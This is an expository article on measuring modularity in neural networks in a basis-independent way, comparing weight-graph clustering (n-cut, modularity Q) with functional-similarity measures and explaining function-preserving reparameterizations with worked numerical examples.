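# Weight connections or shared function: measuring neural network modularity in a way that does not depend on the basis

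## Modules, measures and weights that compute the same function

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that each do a separate job. Engineers design for it, and biologists find it in evolved organisms, but whether artificial neural networks are modular is an open question. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets them without any plan for which part should do what. Researchers who want to understand trained networks would still like to find modules in them. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* that an analyst can inspect modules one at a time and then combine the findings.

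Any search for modules starts from a description of the network, such as its weights, but very different weights can produce the same output for every input. For example, multiplying some weights and dividing others can leave the computation unchanged. If a modularity measure gives a high score before such a change and a low score after it, the score depends at least partly on which of the equivalent sets of weights was used. The dispute over how to measure modularity is largely about which measures avoid this dependence and still detect a real division of labour.

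### Units, graphs and modules

In the simplest kind of network, numbers pass through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes the vector x that the layer before it produced, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b of biases and applies a fixed function σ to every coordinate of the result:

h = σ(Wx + b)

A common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The vector h holds the layer's activations, and a unit is one coordinate of h. Where σ acts on each coordinate separately, a unit is also a neuron.

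One way to look for modules is to consider only how the units are connected, ignoring what they do. Filan and colleagues turn a network into a weighted graph whose nodes are the units, including the inputs and outputs. Edges join units in adjacent layers, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the network weight between the two units. For convolutional image networks, each node is a channel, and the edge weight is the sum of the absolute values in the slice of filter that connects two channels. The graph leaves out the biases, the signs of the weights and the data. A module is then a set of units with strong connections to each other and weak connections to everything else.

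Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, identify modules from the behaviour of units instead. They run the network on a dataset, compute a similarity for every pair of units in a layer, and treat a cluster of mutually similar units as a module. They call this a working definition, not an answer to what a module is. Similarity can be upstream, meaning that two units respond alike to inputs, or downstream, meaning that changing either unit has a similar effect on the output or on the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

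Both approaches sort units into groups. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that does not depend on units. The input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the network is two smaller networks side by side, with output (M₁(x₁), M₂(x₂)). The paper assigns every direction in activation space (any weighted combination of units) to one module or the other. If we describe one layer of this network in new coordinates that each average over units from both sides, every coordinate carries some of M₁ and some of M₂. The computation still splits as cleanly as before, but the split is hard to see by sorting the new coordinates into groups.

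### The n-cut and the modularity score

A partition is a division of the units into groups, the candidate modules. Two formulas for scoring a partition recur throughout the literature.

The first is the normalized cut, or n-cut. Write eᵢⱼ for the weight of the edge between units i and j. The degree of a unit is the sum of the weights of its edges, and the volume vol(X) of a group X is the sum of the degrees of its members. Write cut(X) for the total weight of the edges that lead from X to units outside it. For a partition into k groups X₁, …, Xₖ, Filan and colleagues define

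n-cut = cut(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + cut(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

A low n-cut means that the network is clusterable. Some versions of the formula include a factor of one half, which halves every value but doesn't change any comparison. Filan and colleagues interpret n-cut/k, computed without that factor, as a probability. If a group is chosen at random, and then one of the edge-ends attached to its units is chosen with probability proportional to the edge's weight, n-cut/k is the chance that the edge leads out of the group.

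The second formula is the modularity score Q, which comes from the network scientists Girvan and Newman. It works on any table of edge weights or similarities between units. Following Lange and colleagues, set the similarity of each unit with itself to zero and scale the table S so that all its entries sum to one. Let P be a matrix with a row for each unit and a column for each group, holding a 1 where the unit belongs to the group. With **1** for a vector of ones,

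Q = Tr(PᵀSP) − Tr(PᵀS**1** **1**ᵀSP)

The first term is the share of all similarity that falls inside groups. The second is the share that would fall inside them if connections were random but each unit kept its own total. It equals the sum of the squared shares of similarity attached to each group. This random reference is an example of a null model, the standard against which a score counts as high or low. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of Q for graphs whose edges run between adjacent layers.

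A small network makes both formulas concrete. It has two inputs, two ReLU units and two outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(4x₂ − x₁)

y₁ = 4h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₁ + 4h₂

One group contains x₁, h₁ and y₁, and the second contains the other three. The edges inside each group have total weight 8, and the edges between the groups have total weight 4. Volume counts an inside edge at both ends, so each group has volume 2 × 8 + 4 = 20, and the n-cut is 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4. Four fifths of the edge weight falls inside groups, compared with one half under the reference, so Q = 0.3. If y₁ and y₂ swap groups, the n-cut rises to 1 and Q drops to 0, as expected from random wiring.

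Both n-cut and Q score a particular partition of the units, so scoring a whole network requires a search over partitions. For n-cut, the analyst has to fix the number of groups beforehand, because putting every unit in a single group gives an n-cut of zero, the best possible value. Filan and colleagues use twelve groups in their main experiments and find them with spectral clustering, an approximate method. A single group gives Q = 0, which is no better than chance, so Lange and colleagues can determine the number of groups as part of the search for the largest Q.

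Every such method produces a score and a partition, which are worth distinguishing. Strengthening the four crossing connections in the small network from 1 to 2 raises the lowest n-cut for two groups from 0.4 to about 0.67, but the partition that achieves it stays the same. Two methods can also give a layer nearly equal scores while grouping its units quite differently. A score can mislead without its partition. Filan and colleagues sometimes got n-cuts close to zero from networks trained with a penalty on large weights, apparently because the clustering had split off a few units with almost no connection to the rest. They discarded those networks and trained new ones.

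### Changes of weights that leave the function alone

Take the small network again. Multiply both incoming weights of h₁ by 10 and divide both its outgoing weights by 10:

h₁ = ReLU(40x₁ − 10x₂), h₂ = ReLU(4x₂ − x₁)

y₁ = 0.4h₁ + h₂, y₂ = 0.1h₁ + 4h₂

For the input (2, 1), the original network has activations (7, 2) and the new one has (70, 2), but both output (30, 15). Their outputs also agree for every other input, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. This identity fails for negative c. If the unit had a bias, the bias would have to be multiplied by the same factor as the incoming weights. Every ReLU unit can be rescaled this way, independently of the others. In the weight graph, the edge from x₁ to h₁ has changed from 4 to 40 and the edge from h₁ to y₁ from 4 to 0.4, so a score that uses those edges may change too.

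Rescaling is one kind of function-preserving reparameterization, a change of weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives a general recipe for layers with an elementwise nonlinearity σ. It requires an invertible matrix A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z. Replacing the layer's weights W and bias b with AW and Ab changes its activations from h to Bh. Multiplying the next layer's weight matrix on the right by B⁻¹ cancels this change, so the rest of the network computes the same values as before.

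Which matrices can pass through depends on σ. For ReLU, they are the matrices that reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number, and B is the same as A. In an example from Godfrey and colleagues' supplement, the matrix that sends (z₁, z₂) to (z₂, 2z₁) gives (ReLU(z₂), 2ReLU(z₁)) whether it comes before or after the ReLU. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, only matrices that reorder the units can pass through. Without a nonlinearity, every invertible matrix can.

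A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has two more places where the weights can change without changing the function. One is the attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. The other is the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every block adds its result. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the first case, and Karasan (2026) describes the second in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*.

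| Part of the network | Changes of activations that other weights can undo | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Layer with a sigmoid | reordering of units | Godfrey and colleagues |
| Layer with ReLU or leaky ReLU | reordering, and rescaling by positive factors | Godfrey and colleagues |
| Purely linear layer | any invertible matrix | Godfrey and colleagues |
| Between an attention head's value and output matrices | any invertible matrix of the head's width | Bushnaq and colleagues |
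| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains absorbed | any rotation | Karasan |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | any rotation that keeps the all-ones vector fixed | Karasan |

An attention head works like a linear layer. A value matrix V multiplies the vector at each position, the head takes weighted averages of the results across positions, and an output matrix O multiplies the averages. Averaging over positions does not mix coordinates, so the network's output depends on V and O only through the product OV. Replacing V by CV and O by OC⁻¹ therefore leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix C, which gives a head of width d a total of d² free directions in its weights. The small transformer that Bushnaq and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113 has four heads of width 32, so each head has 1,024 free directions.

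A rotation here is any orthogonal matrix R, one whose transpose is its inverse, so reflections and reorderings count too. Before a block uses the residual stream, a normalization step rescales the vector. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which a rotation does not change, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Because the gains treat the coordinates separately, one first multiplies them into the weight matrices that come next. Any rotation is then possible if every matrix that adds to the stream gets a factor R and every matrix that takes its input from the stream gets R⁻¹. The blocks all add to one running vector, so the same R has to serve for the whole depth of the network. Karasan points to two methods for compressing language models, QuaRot and SpinQuant, that rotate the stream and fold the rotation into the neighbouring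 weights.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and a general rotation changes the mean, so R must also send the vector of ones to itself. In a stream of width 768, the width of GPT-2 small, this condition removes only 767 of the 294,528 free parameters of a rotation.

A hidden layer with ReLU does not have this freedom, and Godfrey and colleagues checked that this matters in practice. They trained a small convolutional network to about 87 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and multiplied the weights and biases of one layer by a random matrix. The matrix either reordered the channels and rescaled them by positive factors, or applied a random rotation. They then froze the network up to that layer and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy with reordering and rescaling, which the next layer can undo exactly.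 With probability one, no change to the next layer's weights can undo a random rotation before a ReLU for all inputs. A ReLU layer thus has a privileged basis, a coordinate system that the architecture singles out.

The table covers changes that preserve the network's function for every input and every setting of the weights. Some networks allow other changes too. For instance, if several ReLU units switch on for exactly the same training inputs, one can mix them to some extent without changing the outputs on those inputs.

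### Coordinates that only the analyst changes

An analyst can also change the description and leave the network alone. Take a ReLU layer with activations h and define new coordinates ĥ = Ch for some invertible matrix C, perhaps a rotation that lines up the axes with the directions in which the activations vary most. The weights stay as they were. To continue the computation from ĥ, one multiplies by C⁻¹ to recover h and carries on. Bushnaq and colleagues do something of this kind in the *Local Interaction Basis* work, where they study each layer in coordinates chosen from its activations and from its effect on the next layer. (They also drop directions that hardly vary or hardly matter, so their C is not strictly invertible.)

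A change of weights that the architecture allows and a change of coordinates made only in the analysis involve the same algebra, so they are easy to confuse. For example, the degeneracy paper by Bushnaq and colleagues considers replacing a layer's activations f with Rf and the following weights W with WR⁻¹, where R is any invertible matrix. In a linear layer, this can be done by changing the weights, because the preceding weights can absorb R. In a ReLU layer, it is in general only a change of coordinates, because no choice of preceding weights will make the layer output Rf.

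If a measure changes under an allowed change of weights, it has different values for two networks that share an architecture and compute the same function, and nobody could tell those networks apart from their inputs and outputs. If it changes only when the analyst rotates a ReLU layer, it could be defended on the grounds that the neurons are the right coordinates and a measure should depend on them.

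### How activations and Jacobians transform

Measures built on behaviour, rather than on raw weights, use a few matrices over and over. The Jacobian of one set of values with respect to another is the matrix of partial derivatives at a given input. For a layer with activations h, the input Jacobian ∂h/∂x records how small changes in the input move the activations, and the output Jacobian J = ∂y/∂h records how small changes in the activations move the output. From the activations and the output Jacobian come two square matrices, with a row and a column for each unit:

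G = average over inputs of hhᵀ

M = average over inputs of JᵀJ

G is the activation matrix. An off-diagonal entry is large when two units tend to be strongly active on the same inputs with consistent signs. M is the sensitivity matrix, and its off-diagonal entries are large when nudging either of two units pushes the output in similar directions. Activations on the data have no component along a direction with eigenvalue zero in G, and small nudges along a direction with eigenvalue zero in M never move the output. Lange and colleagues' covariance similarity takes the absolute values of G's entries after subtracting each unit's mean (apart from a trivial factor), and their output-sensitivity similarity takes the absolute values of M's entries.

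In the small network above, the output is a linear function of h, so J is the matrix of outgoing weights, and M has 17 on the diagonal and 8 off it. Changing the sign of the weight from h₁ to y₂ makes the off-diagonal entries 0, because the two units then change the output in perpendicular directions. The weight graph stays the same because it ignores signs.

Now let the activations become Ah for an invertible matrix A, with everything after the layer adjusted to compensate. For G, the substitution gives

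average of (Ah)(Ah)ᵀ = A · (average of hhᵀ) · Aᵀ = AGAᵀ

The input Jacobian is the derivative of Ah with respect to x, which is A times the old one. For the output Jacobian, write h′ = Ah for the new activations, so that h = A⁻¹h′. By the chain rule, ∂y/∂h′ = JA⁻¹. Putting this into the definition of M gives

average of (JA⁻¹)ᵀ(JA⁻¹) = A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. As a check, multiply the two new Jacobians: JA⁻¹ · A(∂h/∂x) is the old product, so the derivative of the output with respect to the input has not changed, as it must not if the function is the same. For a Jacobian between two hidden layers, with A applied in the earlier one and B in the later, the rule combines both cases, and the Jacobian K becomes BKA⁻¹. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to h, which Lange and colleagues use for another downstream similarity, follows the same rule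 as M.

Rescaling changes G and M in opposite directions. Multiplying h₁ in the small network by 10 multiplies its diagonal entry in G by 100 and divides its diagonal entry in M by 100, from 17 to 0.17. Its off-diagonal entries are multiplied by 10 in G and divided by 10 in M, from 8 to 0.8. The same unit can therefore look very active but unimportant, or nearly inactive but crucial, depending on a scaling that doesn't affect the output. A rotation R changes both matrices in the same way, to RGRᵀ and RMRᵀ, because the inverse of R is its transpose. For any A, the product GM becomes A(GM)A⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as GM. So the individual entries of G and M depend on the coordinates, but some quantities computed from both matrices, such as these eigenvalues, do not. The similarity measures then take the absolute value of each entry, and no comparable rule describes how the results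 change.

### What a measure has to do

Karasan makes the first demand precise. A measure is invariant under a class of changes if no change in the class alters the measure's value. Karasan argues that a measure must be invariant under the changes the architecture allows if it is to be read as a property of the function the network computes. These changes also make a convenient experiment, because the inputs and outputs stay fixed and any change in the measure can only come from its dependence on the coordinates.

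A measure should not have to stay the same under every change that preserves the function, so the class of changes has to be stated. Two networks can compute the same function in quite different ways, one with separate parts and one without, and a measure that had to give both the same value could not show how either is organized inside. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, say that a measure should treat equivalent representations as the same and distinguish the rest.

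Invariance alone is not enough, because a measure that returned 0.5 for every network would also be invariant. A modularity measure must also detect specialization, which means that a group of units serves one identifiable part of the task. Groups that look like modules may not be specialized. Lange and colleagues cite work by Béna and Goodman in which even extremely sparse connections between modules did not always make the modules do separate jobs. Evidence of specialization has to come from intervention, most often ablation, which removes a group of units or holds it fixed to see whether the network loses the ability to do one part of the task but not the rest.

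## The case for the weight graph

One unit can affect another only through a path of nonzero weights. Without such a path, the first unit cannot affect the second on any input, including inputs that nobody has tried. People who look for modules in the weight graph start from this fact, and regard the weights as the mechanism and the activations as what it produces on one set of inputs.

Measuring the weights also takes no data. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which Filan and colleagues later replaced with their 2021 paper, presents this as a feature of its definition, since one can study a network's modules without choosing a distribution of inputs. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) likewise point out in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* that they can build the graph without using a dataset or running the network.

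Correlations in a dataset cannot directly affect a measure based on the weight graph. Suppose the small network from the previous section had no crossing connections, so that h₁ = ReLU(4x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(4x₂). If x₁ and x₂ are equal on every input in the dataset, the two units have identical activations, and a measure based on correlation will put them in one group. The weight graph has two disconnected parts whatever the dataset.

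However, the argument is conclusive only for missing paths. A network trained in the ordinary way has almost no weights that are exactly zero, so nearly every unit in a layer can affect every unit in the next. To find groups in such a network, one has to assume that larger weights mean stronger influence. Most objections to the weight graph are objections to this assumption.

### From weights to clusters

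Before clustering the graph, Filan and colleagues drop units that have lost all their weights. In convolutional networks, they also leave out the input and the fully connected layers at the end. When there is batch normalization between two convolutional layers, which standardizes each channel and then multiplies it by a learned factor γ, they divide the weights by the running standard deviation and multiply them by γ.

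Let A be the matrix of edge weights and D the diagonal matrix of the units' degrees. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A, and its normalized form is D⁻¹L. To see why this matrix helps, give every unit i a number uᵢ. Then

uᵀLu = sum over all edges of eᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ)²

This sum is small when strongly connected units have similar numbers. Giving every unit the same number makes the sum zero but does not separate the units, so further assignments must keep the sum low while differing from the earlier ones. These assignments are the eigenvectors of D⁻¹L with the lowest eigenvalues.

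For the original small network, the two lowest eigenvalues are 0 and 0.4. The first eigenvector is 1 for every unit. The second is 1 for x₁, h₁ and y₁ and −1 for the other three, so its signs give the two groups. The sum of the k lowest eigenvalues is at most the n-cut of any partition into k groups. Here the sum is 0.4, which is also the n-cut of this partition, so no other division into two groups has a lower n-cut.

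In a trained network the eigenvectors are rarely so clean. Filan and colleagues take the twelve with the lowest eigenvalues, which gives each unit twelve coordinates, and group the resulting points with k-means. This algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps. The n-cut of the final partition is the network's score. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the lowest possible n-cut in general, so a partition with a lower n-cut than the reported one may exist.

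The choice of twelve groups is somewhat arbitrary. When Filan and colleagues tried four, seven and ten groups on fully connected networks, their conclusions held, but with two groups no network was more clusterable than its shuffled copies. The n-cuts for different numbers of groups are also hard to compare. *Identification of Natural Modularity*, a forum post from a 2022 research training programme, gives the example of a deck of cards in which every two cards that share a suit or a face value are connected. Dividing the deck by suit gives an n-cut of 0.8, and dividing it by face value gives 10.4. A commenter on the post suggests dividing each n-cut by the number of groups, which gives 0.2 and 0.8. That still doesn't determine how many groups to use, because dividing the deck into two pairs of suits gives an even lower score, 0.13.

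### How clusterable trained networks are

The 2020 results come from fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. After ordinary training, pruning set the smallest 90 per cent of the weights to zero as training continued. With four groups, randomly initialized networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45. Pruned networks averaged 2.00 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 1.88 on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images).

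Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, lowered these averages to 1.84 and 1.73, although it might have been expected to raise them because it discourages units from relying on only a few others. The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, where only one of ten networks trained without dropout had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its copies with randomly shuffled weights. Five had a higher n-cut than all their copies. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the trained networks as still rather monolithic in absolute terms.

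The 2021 paper covers more kinds of network and uses twelve groups. The table shows the average n-cut over five networks of each kind, next to the average for copies in which Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer.

| Network and training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
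| The same, pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned, with a penalty on absolute weights | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG convolutional, CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| The same, pruned, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Dividing these values by twelve gives the share of edge weight at a typical group that leads out of the group. This share is about 70 per cent in a pruned MNIST network trained with dropout, compared with about 86 per cent in a randomly initialized network. The clusters are statistically significant, but they are far from separate. Six large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, also had lower n-cuts than nearly all their shuffled copies, but some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.125, compared with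 4.185 for its shuffled copies.

Filan and colleagues also tested whether the n-cut responds to tasks with separable parts. They trained networks on images of two digits side by side. In one version the two digits always matched, and in the other they were independent and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The second task rewards processing the two halves separately. Pruned networks trained on it had n-cuts 0.72 below those of their shuffled copies, compared with 0.11 for the first task. On the clothing images, the task with independent halves gave the higher n-cut, though the gap to the shuffled copies was still somewhat larger. They also trained networks on a mix of MNIST and images of vertical lines, expecting them to devote separate regions to the two kinds of image and so to have lower n-cuts than networks trained on either dataset alone. The n-cuts were instead between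 those for the two datasets.

The result hardest to reconcile with a functional reading comes from networks trained on random noise with random labels. Networks that could not learn the labels were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. But when the dataset was small enough to memorize, pruned networks trained without dropout reached an average n-cut of 8.75, slightly lower than on MNIST, even though random labels have no sub-tasks to divide up. Filan and colleagues conclude that clusterability is a by-product of learning or memorization. That fits the data, but it means a low n-cut alone is not evidence that the groups do different jobs. Later work found some evidence that the clusters matter functionally. When Hod and colleagues removed clusters from image networks, they found important ones more often than among random groups of the same size, though the clusters were not always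 more important on average.

The score also depends on the initial weights. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly assigned hidden units to ten groups, then strengthened the weights within groups and weakened those between them. After training and pruning on MNIST, these networks had an average n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, with practically the same accuracy.

### Biases, silent units and idle weights

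The weight graph leaves out biases, although a bias can decide whether a ReLU unit ever fires. Give h₁ in the small network a bias of −5 and let both inputs range from 0 to 1:

h₁ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂ − 5)

The sum in brackets never exceeds −1, so h₁ is always zero and both outputs depend only on h₂, with y₁ = h₂ and y₂ = 4h₂. The weight graph is the same as before, with two groups and an n-cut of 0.4, but half its edge weight belongs to edges of h₁, which has no effect on the outputs.

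A bias carries no information from one unit to another, and a node for the constant 1, connected to every unit, would link units that have nothing else in common. This is a reason to leave biases out of the graph, but it doesn't help with h₁, whose edges should not count.

An analyst can find some silent units without data. If the range of the inputs is known, as it is for pixels, the weights and bias give an upper limit on the sum inside the ReLU, and the analyst can delete any unit whose limit is zero or less. The same calculation works for later layers, though the limits get looser with depth. Finding the remaining silent units requires running the network on data, and part of the method's appeal is that it doesn't need any. Filan and colleagues delete only the units that have no weights left.

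Training can remove some of these units from the graph if it penalizes large weights. When a ReLU unit is zero on every training input, the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is also zero, so the penalty shrinks them towards zero. Without a penalty, the weights keep the size they had when the unit stopped activating. Pruning by size may then leave them in place, because it removes small weights whether or not they are useful.

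A defender of the weight graph can also reply that a unit silent on the training data may fire on other inputs. That is a good reason to keep the unit when asking what the network could do in unfamiliar conditions. The n-cut then describes possible influence, and two groups of units could have strong possible influence on each other while doing separate work on the actual task.

Large weights that carry no varying signal are a harder problem. If a unit has the value 3 on every input, its outgoing weights, however large, only pass on constants. One could add these constants to the next layer's biases and delete the edges. Weights can also cancel. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, weights of 10 and −10 from them into one unit contribute nothing, but they add 20 to the graph's total edge weight. Both cases depend on the inputs, so they cannot be detected from the weights alone.

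Individual weights vary enormously in how much they matter. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single weights to zero in four small language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. The changes in the loss ranged from more than 10⁻³ to less than 10⁻⁶, and the smallest were indistinguishable from measurement noise. An edge in the weight graph can therefore have almost no effect on the model's predictions. The sample included weights of many sizes, so this doesn't prove that large weights often have so little effect.

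### The scale of a unit's weights

Filan and colleagues trained networks to be clusterable by penalizing the second, third and fourth lowest eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, which are low when the graph divides easily. Training could have reduced this penalty by rescaling units, which they note would not have made the network more modular "in any real sense". To prevent this, they rescaled each hidden unit after every training step so that the vector of its incoming weights and bias had length √2, and adjusted the outgoing weights to compensate. In small pruned networks, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, while test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent.

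They normalize only when they train with this penalty. The n-cuts in the table above come from weights at whatever scale training left them. Normalizing before measuring would also be easy, and it would give every rescaled version of a network the same n-cut, because all versions would end up with the same normalized weights. But the choice of normalization rule would still be a convention. One could instead make the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit equal in length, the scale that a penalty on squared weights favours, and the n-cut would generally be different.

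The adjustment for batch normalization solves part of the problem in convolutional networks. Multiplying a channel's incoming weights by 10 also multiplies its standard deviation by 10, so dividing one by the other removes that arbitrary factor. A second arbitrary factor remains, because one can multiply γ and the channel's bias by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10 to compensate. The running standard deviation is also computed from the training data. It is stored in the network, so the analyst doesn't need the data, but the graph is no longer built from learned weights alone.

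### Transformers with very few weights

The weight graph of an ordinary transformer depends on even more arbitrary choices, since rotating the residual stream mixes its channels and changes the edges attached to them. This problem largely goes away if most weights are exactly zero. Almost any rotation would replace those zeros with nonzero numbers, so a network trained to have few nonzero weights has a privileged basis even in its residual stream. Positive rescaling changes the sizes of the weights but can't create or delete edges.

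Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models of this kind on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They restricted the biases in the same way, which limits how much a graph of weights can leave out. The nodes of their graph are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a block reads from or writes to a residual stream channel, and the edges are the nonzero weights.

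For each of twenty simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task when every other node was fixed at its average activation. The resulting circuits were roughly sixteen times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The two neurons and the attention channels it uses have 41 edges in total, 32 of which play no part in this task. Because the total of 41 is small, Gao and colleagues are hopeful that one could trace such a circuit from the weights alone.

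This is evidence that weights can be a good place to look, but not yet evidence for clustering them. Gao and colleagues found the circuits by running the models on chosen tasks, and their main measure is the number of edges in a circuit, which doesn't measure whether the whole graph divides into groups. The method also requires training new and very inefficient models, which Gao and colleagues expect are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

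Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether individual weights in these models have a function that can be described. They gave a language model the places in a text where removing a weight mattered most, and it wrote a short rule for when the weight is needed. The weight counted as interpretable if the rule also held on new text. About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model passed, compared with 9.6 per cent in a second sparse model, 1.5 per cent in a dense model with the same architecture as that second model, and 0.4 per cent in the dense model Pythia-70m. So the idea that each edge stands for one recognizable connection has some support in sparse models but very little in dense models, which contain most weights.

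### Grouping units by their wiring

Another way to get a graph of present and absent connections is to apply a threshold after training. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, trained networks with a penalty that drives unneeded weights towards zero and then kept only the connections whose absolute weight exceeded a threshold. They also define groups differently from Filan and colleagues, putting units in a layer together if they receive connections from the same units and send connections to the same units. Units in the same layer have no direct connections, so they can't be grouped by how strongly they connect to each other.

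Their model gives each group c a size π(c), a probability τ(c, i) that an incoming connection to the group comes from unit i in the layer before, and a probability τ′(c, j) that an outgoing connection leads to unit j in the layer after. The probability that a given unit belongs to group c is then proportional to

π(c) × product of τ(c, i) over the unit's incoming connections × product of τ′(c, j) over its outgoing connections

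A procedure called expectation-maximization alternates between assigning units to groups with this formula and re-estimating the probabilities from those assignments. In a first test, Watanabe and colleagues generated data from three independent networks and trained one larger network on all of it. Their method correctly divided the trained network into three. It still worked almost perfectly when they added up to seven random links between groups in the source networks, but began to fail at eight.

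The same paper shows that correlated inputs can influence which weights training produces, even though they cannot distort the measurement of finished weights. Watanabe and colleagues trained 300 networks on data with three independent parts and found that those with a higher modularity score Q tended to make smaller errors on new data, with a correlation of −0.58. They then made the three sets of inputs increasingly similar. When each input in the other two sets was 80 per cent a copy of an input in the first, the correlation was practically zero. A well-trained network no longer had to keep the three parts separate, because it could get much the same information from any of them.

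Watanabe's networks use sigmoid units, which don't allow rescaling, so the threshold avoids that ambiguity, but it has others. In *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino acknowledge that the simplified structure they draw from the groups changes greatly with the thresholds chosen. This version of the method treats positive and negative connections separately. But because σ(z) = 1 − σ(−z), one can reverse the sign of a sigmoid unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights without changing the network's output, as long as one adjusts the next layer's biases. This can change a grouping based on signed weights, but not one based on absolute weights.

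The 2018 paper also uses data to find out what each group does. Watanabe and colleagues replace one input with its average and record how much the group's activations change, then replace the group's activations with their averages and record how much each output changes. *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018), from later that year, no longer uses connections to form the groups. The earlier groupings could change greatly with the number of groups, and there was no criterion for choosing that number. The measured effects also did not show whether a group pushed an output up or down. The new method groups units by their correlations with every input and output and produces a grouping for every possible number of groups. It treats two units as having the same role if their correlations are exact opposites.

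## The case for functional similarity, upstream and downstream

Watanabe's later method groups units by their correlations instead of their connections. This fits a more general view that a module is a set of units that do the same job, and that connections matter only as far as they support that job. Lange and colleagues defend this view by pointing out that parts with different jobs often have to share information. In a cluttered photograph, for example, knowing what an object is makes it easier to find where it is. A network that identifies and locates objects well could therefore have strong connections between its "what" units and its "where" units, and a search for groups with weak connections between them would miss the division.

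The case for functional similarity needs a definition of "doing the same job", and Lange and colleagues' pairwise similarity measures provide one. All of these measures depend on the choice of inputs, and some also depend on the task, through the loss.

Lange and colleagues also considered comparing whole groups of units to find ones with different representations. But existing ways of comparing groups are very sensitive to how many units each group has, and it isn't obvious how to correct for this without favouring large or small groups. Comparing pairs of units avoids this problem but can miss dependencies among three or more units. Suppose two units are independent random bits, and a third is on exactly when the first two differ. Every pair is uncorrelated, even though any two units determine the third.

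### Four kinds of similarity

Write xₖ for the k-th of K inputs, hᵢ(xₖ) for the activation of unit i on that input, h̄ᵢ for the unit's mean activation, y for the network's output and L for the loss on one input. The four similarities are:

Covariance: Sᵢⱼ = |sum over k of (hᵢ(xₖ) − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ(xₖ) − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1)

Input sensitivity: S = |average over inputs of (∂h/∂x)(∂h/∂x)ᵀ|

Output sensitivity: S = |average over inputs of (∂y/∂h)ᵀ(∂y/∂h)|

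Loss Hessian: Sᵢⱼ = |average over inputs of ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ|

The bars around a matrix mean the absolute value of each entry. The averaging comes before the absolute value, so two units that push the output in the same direction on half the inputs and in opposite directions on the other half can have an output sensitivity of zero.

Covariance and input sensitivity are upstream measures. Two units have high covariance if their activations rise and fall together across the dataset, or if one rises whenever the other falls. They have high input sensitivity if their activations respond to changes in the same pixels.

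Output sensitivity and the loss Hessian are downstream measures. Output sensitivity is high for two units if small changes in either one move the output along the same line. The Hessian follows Lipson's proposal to measure how much the system's function depends on a part, and then how much that dependence depends on other parts. The derivative of the loss with respect to hᵢ measures the effect of unit i, and the second derivative with respect to hᵢ and hⱼ measures how this effect changes when hⱼ changes.

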